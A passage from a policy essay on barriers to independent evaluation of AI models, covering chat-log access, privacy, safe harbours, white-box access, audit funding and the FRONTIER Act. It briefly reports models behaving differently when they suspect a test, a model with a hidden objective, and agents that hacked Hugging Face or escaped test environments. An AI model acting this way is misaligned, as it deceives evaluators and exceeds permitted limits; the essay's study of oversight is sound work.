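Companies have since made the most progress on statistics. Anthropic has published its Economic Index since February 2025, showing which kinds of work people use Claude for. In September 2025, OpenAI and economists including Harvard's David Deming published an analysis of about 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations. They found that more than 70% of use was unrelated to work. A month later, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people.

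OpenAI's suicide estimate is the kind of figure Nicholas wanted, because it measures a problem that had been only a worrying possibility. But OpenAI defined the category, built the classifier and chose when to publish. Outsiders can't read a sample of the conversations to check how many the classifier missed. They also can't investigate follow-up questions, such as how often ChatGPT's reply made matters worse.

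Researchers can already collect some conversations without the companies' help. The Allen Institute for AI offered people free use of ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their chats, and gathered a million conversations. People who choose to chat through a research site may behave differently from people who confide in an app in private, so the collection is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. ChatGPT's users can also download their own histories and share them with researchers. A browser extension would make sharing easier, but it could break the company's terms, so Nicholas wants lawmakers to protect researchers who build such tools with users' consent.

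### The privacy objection

Companies' best reason to refuse direct access is that people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. A description of someone's job, town and illness may identify them even without their name. Consent doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a user can donate a conversation about a friend's divorce without the friend's agreement.

In January 2026, a US federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to *The New York Times* and other publishers that were suing it over copyright. OpenAI had objected on privacy grounds. The court considered the users adequately protected because OpenAI would remove identifying details and the lawyers would have to keep the material confidential. The order shows that a company can prepare large numbers of chat logs for outsiders. It is weaker support for giving logs to researchers,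 because the publishers had a legal claim to evidence and a court could punish their lawyers for a leak.

Nicholas accepts that technical protections may never make direct access to raw logs safe enough. One alternative is a data clean room, where researchers run an analysis without taking any conversations away. Another is differential privacy, which adds random noise to each result so that it reveals almost nothing about any one person. Suppose 40,000 people asked a chatbot where to vote, and 12 were directed to the wrong place. Noise that typically changes a count by about 10 would make no practical difference to the first figure but would make the second useless. The method is much better for studying common uses than rare harms, unless the researcher can combine data from many more people.

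Companies' worries about trade secrets are easier to meet, because rivals would gain very little from a table of totals.

The most practical arrangement may be for researchers to send OpenAI a question and receive only the totals. For example, a researcher could define bad voting advice and supply a classifier to detect it, and OpenAI could run the classifier on a random sample of conversations. Researchers could test the classifier beforehand on donated conversations, which they are allowed to read. OpenAI already analyses its logs automatically, so it would mainly need to accept questions from outsiders. If the Commission designated ChatGPT, a regulator could order this kind of analysis under Article 40, and OpenAI would no longer decide which questions to answer.

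## Which barriers to remove first

Most reforms help only some researchers. An order to analyse ChatGPT's logs, for example, would not help a linguist who needs log-probabilities or a journalist with a suspended account. Governments have limited money, staff and political attention, so they have to decide which barriers to remove first.

There are no reliable counts of the researchers each barrier affects and no official estimates of what removing it would cost taxpayers, so those two columns of the table are rough judgements.

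| Barrier | Who can remove it | Researchers affected | Public cost | Security risk of removing it | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APIs that hide scores and reasoning, and models that developers retire | Developers | Very many: more than 20,000 papers in one archive used closed models | Almost none | Low for scores, higher for raw reasoning | Strong |
| Terms of service and account suspensions | Developers or legislatures | Many of those who test for harmful outputs | Almost none | Low for a promise not to sue, moderate for protected accounts | Strong that suspensions happen, weak on how many studies they stop |
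| Section 1201 of US copyright law | The Librarian of Congress, Congress or the courts | Probably few | Almost none | Low | Weak |
| Small access programmes and slow clearance | Developers and universities | Many of those without a research budget | Low | Low | Good on the programmes' terms, weak on clearance |
| The cost of agent tests and large open-weight models | Governments, other funders and developers | Most groups that test agents | High | Low | Strong on prices, weak on abandoned studies |
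| Restricted releases | Developers and the US government | Few for Mythos, a great many under a nationality rule | Low | High for models skilled at cyberattacks | Strong on events, weak on the government's reasons |
| Narrow scope and redactions for embedded evaluators | Developers or legislatures | A handful directly, plus everyone who relies on their reports | Low, unless the state pays for audits | High, because they see trade secrets | Strong |
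| Vague or narrow European access rules | The AI Office and other regulators | Evaluators whom developers choose, and vetted researchers | Moderate, mainly for staff | Moderate, including risks to privacy | Clear on the rules, weak on enforcement |

In most of these cases, a developer or a government can refuse access without giving a reason that anyone can challenge. Anthropic doesn't explain why it rejects an application for credits, and the White House hasn't published its framework for reviewing new models. The Section 1201 review and the Digital Services Act are partial exceptions, because officials decide under a published procedure.

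The barriers differ most in what it would take to remove them. A company can promise not to sue in a page of text, but somebody has to pay for computing every year. Embedded evaluation depends on people a developer trusts with its secrets, and there are few of them.

### Eight recommendations in no order

The US government drew up a broad list of remedies in March 2024. Goodman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, made eight recommendations for NTIA, the agency that later supported a copyright exemption for AI testing. NTIA had received more than 1,400 comments from the public. The recommendations fell into three groups:

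- guidance on how to audit AI systems, what developers should disclose, and who is liable for harm;
- support for outside evaluation, including computing, test data, red teaming and a permanently funded NAIRR, along with research into testing and into tools for safe access;
- requirements, including independent audits of high-risk systems where needed, more expertise across government, and sound AI practices from government contractors.

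Goodman didn't rank the eight and encouraged policymakers to consider each one independently. This is little help to a legislature that has time for only one bill. Goodman did note that an audit requirement might have to start late because there were too few auditors to check every high-risk system, but also expected the requirement to make the profession grow faster.

Nearly three years later, NAIRR has a permanent office but no permanent budget for computing, and Congress is still considering whether to require audits of the largest developers.

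### Protect good-faith research

In their 2025 brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Klyman and colleagues wrote that a safe harbour "should be a top priority for policymakers". They expected it to increase the scale, diversity and independence of testing.

Thousands of specialists could test these models, and no company can know which specialist will notice the next serious flaw. A legal protection that depends on researchers' conduct is open to all of them, including critics a developer would never select. It also takes almost no money from other reforms.

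Klyman and colleagues would give companies the first chance to act. In July 2023, many AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but more than a year later the results were uneven. If companies don't adopt safe harbours voluntarily, Klyman and colleagues want policymakers to mandate them, as the EU has done for research on social media.

The evidence for protecting researchers' accounts is stronger than the evidence for legal protection, because most of the documented harm is account suspensions. Klyman and colleagues also cited Section 1201 as a legal risk four months after the Register of Copyrights had concluded that the section probably didn't cover this research. Neither protection would give researchers any information that APIs don't already return.

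### Give qualified evaluators deeper access

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, many more researchers with ordinary accounts might all get reassuring results that are wrong for the same reason. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a collaboration with the auditing nonprofit AVERI, gives this as the main reason to deepen researchers' access before extending it to more people.

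Some evidence supports this worry. In one analysis, Anthropic used a method that turns a model's activations into written explanations. The explanations showed signs 16% of the time that the model suspected it was being tested, although the model's own text never mentioned a test.

Besides making deeper access standard, Apollo Research proposes parity, meaning that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. This is a clever rule because it would adapt as the developer's methods change, unlike a fixed list of access rights, which would soon be out of date.

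Brundage and colleagues, in a paper led by AVERI, propose that auditors examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before anyone outside has used it. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, where auditors would see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels aren't feasible yet.

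Apollo Research and AVERI would both gain influence from such a system. Their argument is persuasive for research on deception, where results can change if the model's input looks like a test. It is weaker for a study of how a public chatbot treats its users, because a researcher can send requests that look just like ordinary users' requests.

### Pay for computing and evaluators

Permission to run a test doesn't help a group much if it can't afford to run it. Tech Policy Press argues that outside auditing is often limited because private companies control most of the data and computing power it requires.

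Money can sometimes substitute for deeper access. In the fairness experiment by Goyal and colleagues, a larger probe, which takes more computing, cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, generally more than access to the classifiers' internals did. A funder could therefore make a similar audit more accurate by paying for more computing, without persuading the developer to reveal anything.

Independent funding would also make evaluators less reliant on the companies they test. A law that requires audits won't work without auditors, which is a reason to pay for training before the law takes effect. But the profession doesn't have to be large first. If Goodman was right, a firm start date for compulsory audits would itself persuade organisations to hire and train auditors.

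This approach is limited because researchers can't buy access that a developer doesn't sell. A university with a $10 million budget could still be unable to see GPT-6 Astra's activations.

### Make access a legal duty

Evaluators who depend on a company's consent have to accept its terms, even after something has gone wrong. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days in OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. The researchers could investigate only seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

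California's SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the hack, because the law defines critical incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that the public learned about this and similar failures only because the companies chose to disclose them.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would replace some of this discretion with a duty. Its strictest rules cover companies that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. It would work as follows:

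1. The Commerce Department licenses independent verification organisations, and each of these companies has to hire one.
2. On request, the company promptly gives the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. This includes information about models that it uses only internally.
3. The verifier reports to the company and the department at least every six months.
4. The company publishes the report within 30 days. It may remove trade secrets and a few other kinds of sensitive information, but has to describe and justify the redactions. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general can ask the department to review them.

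A company that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which Freedman leads, expects competing verifiers to improve their methods.

Competition could also make verifiers lenient, since each developer would choose its own verifier. As a safeguard, the bill requires the department to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The threat of losing a licence could deter leniency, but the revocation might come only after a dangerous model had been in use for months.

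The access duty benefits only verifiers and covers only catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A researcher who studies bias would gain nothing from it. Companies have a different complaint, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a critic of the "aggressive auditing regime" and of the rules on sharing data.

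### Put security first

Researchers can usually do a study later if a government delays it, but nobody can get back every copy of a model's weights once someone steals them. This is a good reason to build safeguards before widening access to the most dangerous models.

*How Does Access Impact Risk?*, a study by the Institute for Security and Technology, drew on six months of working groups, interviews and a survey. It concluded that the risk of malicious use increases with access, and called for technical mechanisms and policies to control it. The risk of reinforcing social bias did not rise steadily with access.

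To address similar concerns, NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) advised developers to vet researchers before giving them sensitive components, and to monitor and limit what they could do. It also noted that an API reduces the risk because researchers don't access the model directly.

IST's scale runs up to downloadable weights, which a developer can't monitor or withdraw. Most researchers who want to study a closed model ask for much less. Security is a strong reason to withhold a version of Mythos without filters, but a weak reason to refuse a linguist a few log-probabilities from a model already on sale.

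### Three invented projects

A study may face several barriers, but often only one is stopping it at the moment. Removing the others changes nothing until someone removes that barrier, which economists would call the binding constraint. The three projects below are invented examples.

In the first, a university group wants to know whether a chatbot judges job applicants differently based on the names on their CVs. It has an account, its university's clearance and a $1,000 grant. It plans to test six groups of names with 10,000 CVs each, so it needs 60,000 answers. If the model writes 5,000 tokens per answer, the output will cost $6,000 at Gemini 4 Carbon's price of $20 per million tokens.

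The grant pays for only 10,000 answers, or about 1,670 per group. If the chatbot recommends roughly half the applicants, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is 3.4 percentage points. With all 60,000 answers, it falls to 1.4 points. The small study could easily miss a real two-point gap that the large one would probably detect.

Another $5,000 would let this study proceed. Access to the model's activations would add little, because the group can measure the gap from the answers. A safe harbour wouldn't help either, since asking a model to judge a CV is an ordinary request that is unlikely to get anyone suspended.

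In the second project, an interpretability group wants to know whether a closed model internally recognises safety tests even when there is no mention of them in its reasoning. The group has plenty of money, but buying more credits would only give it more text. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not.

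The second group needs the developer to run its analysis on the model's activations and return the results. The analysis might not need many activations. In Goyal's test of lie detection, one layer was nearly enough for three of the four models, but for the fourth, Mistral, deeper layers kept helping.

In the third project, an auditing nonprofit wants to know whether a laboratory monitors all the AI agents its staff use. The evidence is in the laboratory's logs and its employees' knowledge, so more computing power or access to the model's weights wouldn't help. The nonprofit needs a right to inspect records and interview staff. The FRONTIER Act would give it that right if it got a licence and the laboratory hired it.

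| Reform | Test of chatbot bias | Interpretability study | Audit of internal use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another $5,000 for queries | Can proceed | No change | No change |
| A promise not to sue or suspend researchers | No change | No change | No change |
| Analysis of activations on the developer's servers | No change | Can proceed | No change |
| A right to inspect records and interview staff | No change | No change | Can proceed |

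The safe harbour would become essential if the first project changed slightly, though it looks useless here. Suppose the group tested how easily it could get the chatbot to produce racist abuse. The company might close the group's account after a few hundred attempts, and the extra $5,000 would go unspent.

### Where the views conflict

Supporters of broad access and supporters of deep access disagree less than their priorities suggest. In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask companies to give embedded evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees. They also want broader access for independent researchers, and say that embedding should not replace it. Brundage and colleagues include safe harbours among their next steps.

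Proposals to protect outside researchers differ on who should qualify. Brundage and colleagues would protect only those who follow established best practices for auditors, and are wary of leaving nobody liable for harm. Klyman and colleagues would protect good-faith researchers who obey the law and the rules on disclosing flaws, conditions that an independent artist such as Reid Southen could meet more easily. This broader rule is better for tests of public products, which need no secret information, but the stricter one makes sense for people who handle unreleased models.

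Whether access should be voluntary or compulsory is a deeper conflict. ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) quotes Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, who argued that voluntary frameworks adapt faster to new risks. She wanted American businesses to hire more engineers rather than more auditors and lawyers.

By July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supported outside scrutiny before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September the three companies were discussing an industry body to test advanced models. Such a body could start work long before Congress passed a law.

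But a company can support outside testing in general and still refuse a particular test. That same month, Anthropic declined one by the British institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

Compulsion gives governments more power, which they can misuse. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre were informally reporting to the White House, raising concerns about the centre's independence. A department under political pressure might license friendly verifiers or ignore an awkward report. Public licensing rules and a right of appeal to the courts would reduce that risk. Secrecy can harm voluntary schemes too. Semafor found that companies outside the White House's briefings might not join its review because they knew too little about it.

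Federal law could even reduce access temporarily. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose new duties on auditing and incident reporting, according to BillTrack50. The Illinois legislature has passed SB 315, which requires independent audits, according to IAPP. The federal bill gives the largest developers up to a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable one gets its licence. If it overrode state law immediately, audits in Illinois could end well before federal ones began.

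People also disagree about how much outside access increases the risk of leaks. AI companies worry that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). They have discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

Both precautions have drawbacks. An engineer may not speak freely to an evaluator while a colleague listens, and the AI Evaluator Forum asks in its letter for candid one-on-one conversations. There are already few evaluators, and a ban on working at two companies would leave even fewer for each company. One of Reuters' sources said that a company's important trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, so an evaluator can't always avoid them.

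The known security incidents, such as the theft of METR's key, don't establish how large the risk is. They support strict security for organisations that handle dangerous models or trade secrets, but not for a university group that tests an ordinary product for bias.

### What each institution could do first

Several reforms cost little and could be made together, because none would use up much of the money or trust that another needs. Developers could promise not to sue good-faith researchers, give longer notice before retiring a model, return a few chosen log-probabilities to verified researchers, and let every evaluator describe the limits on its access. Governments could publish their rules for restricting models, leaving out details that would help attackers.

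Computing grants and evaluators' salaries compete for the same money. If an evaluator costs $250,000 a year, $20 million would pay for either nearly 580 eight-run agent studies or only 80 evaluators for one year. Deep access also requires developers to trust more organisations with their secrets. Compulsory audits, government tests and embedded pilots would all need some of the same specialists.

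Better technology, such as sealed tests in secure enclaves, could ease both shortages. Charnock and colleagues call for tools to make controlled access cheaper and more secure.

A legislature could begin by amending its hacking law and voiding contract terms that forbid good-faith testing, since neither change needs a new agency. Next, it could require developers to report serious incidents, including models escaping their test environments, even when nobody has been hurt. A duty to admit auditors should come last, because it needs rules, licences and trained people. The legislature could pass all three measures in one act with different start dates, so that auditors would know when to expect demand. In the United States, Congress should leave state audits in place until federal ones have started.

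A funding agency can't force a company to open its models, so it should first pay for studies that need only money. Grants of $5,000 for queries, decided within weeks, would let projects like the invented CV test go ahead. The agency could ask every applicant what would still stop the study if it were funded, and use the answers to help judge which barriers matter most and where to spend next. After that, it could fund tools for controlled access and then multi-year salaries for evaluators, especially in subjects that companies and private donors neglect. Buying large numbers of chips can wait, since researchers can rent them for many studies.

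The European AI Office already has legal powers, so it could start by publishing what it considers adequate access. It could then easily check whether companies that signed the Code of Practice have published their criteria for choosing evaluators. It would only then need to take on harder disputes, such as whether a three-day test was long enough or whether evaluators should have received activations. Apollo Research's parity rule would be a useful starting point for these, because a company would have to explain why outsiders needed less access than its own staff.

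American agencies have fewer powers over developers, but they are also customers. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits in their purchasing requirements, with stricter rules for uses such as health and defence. An agency could ask for an independent audit before renewing a contract for an AI model.
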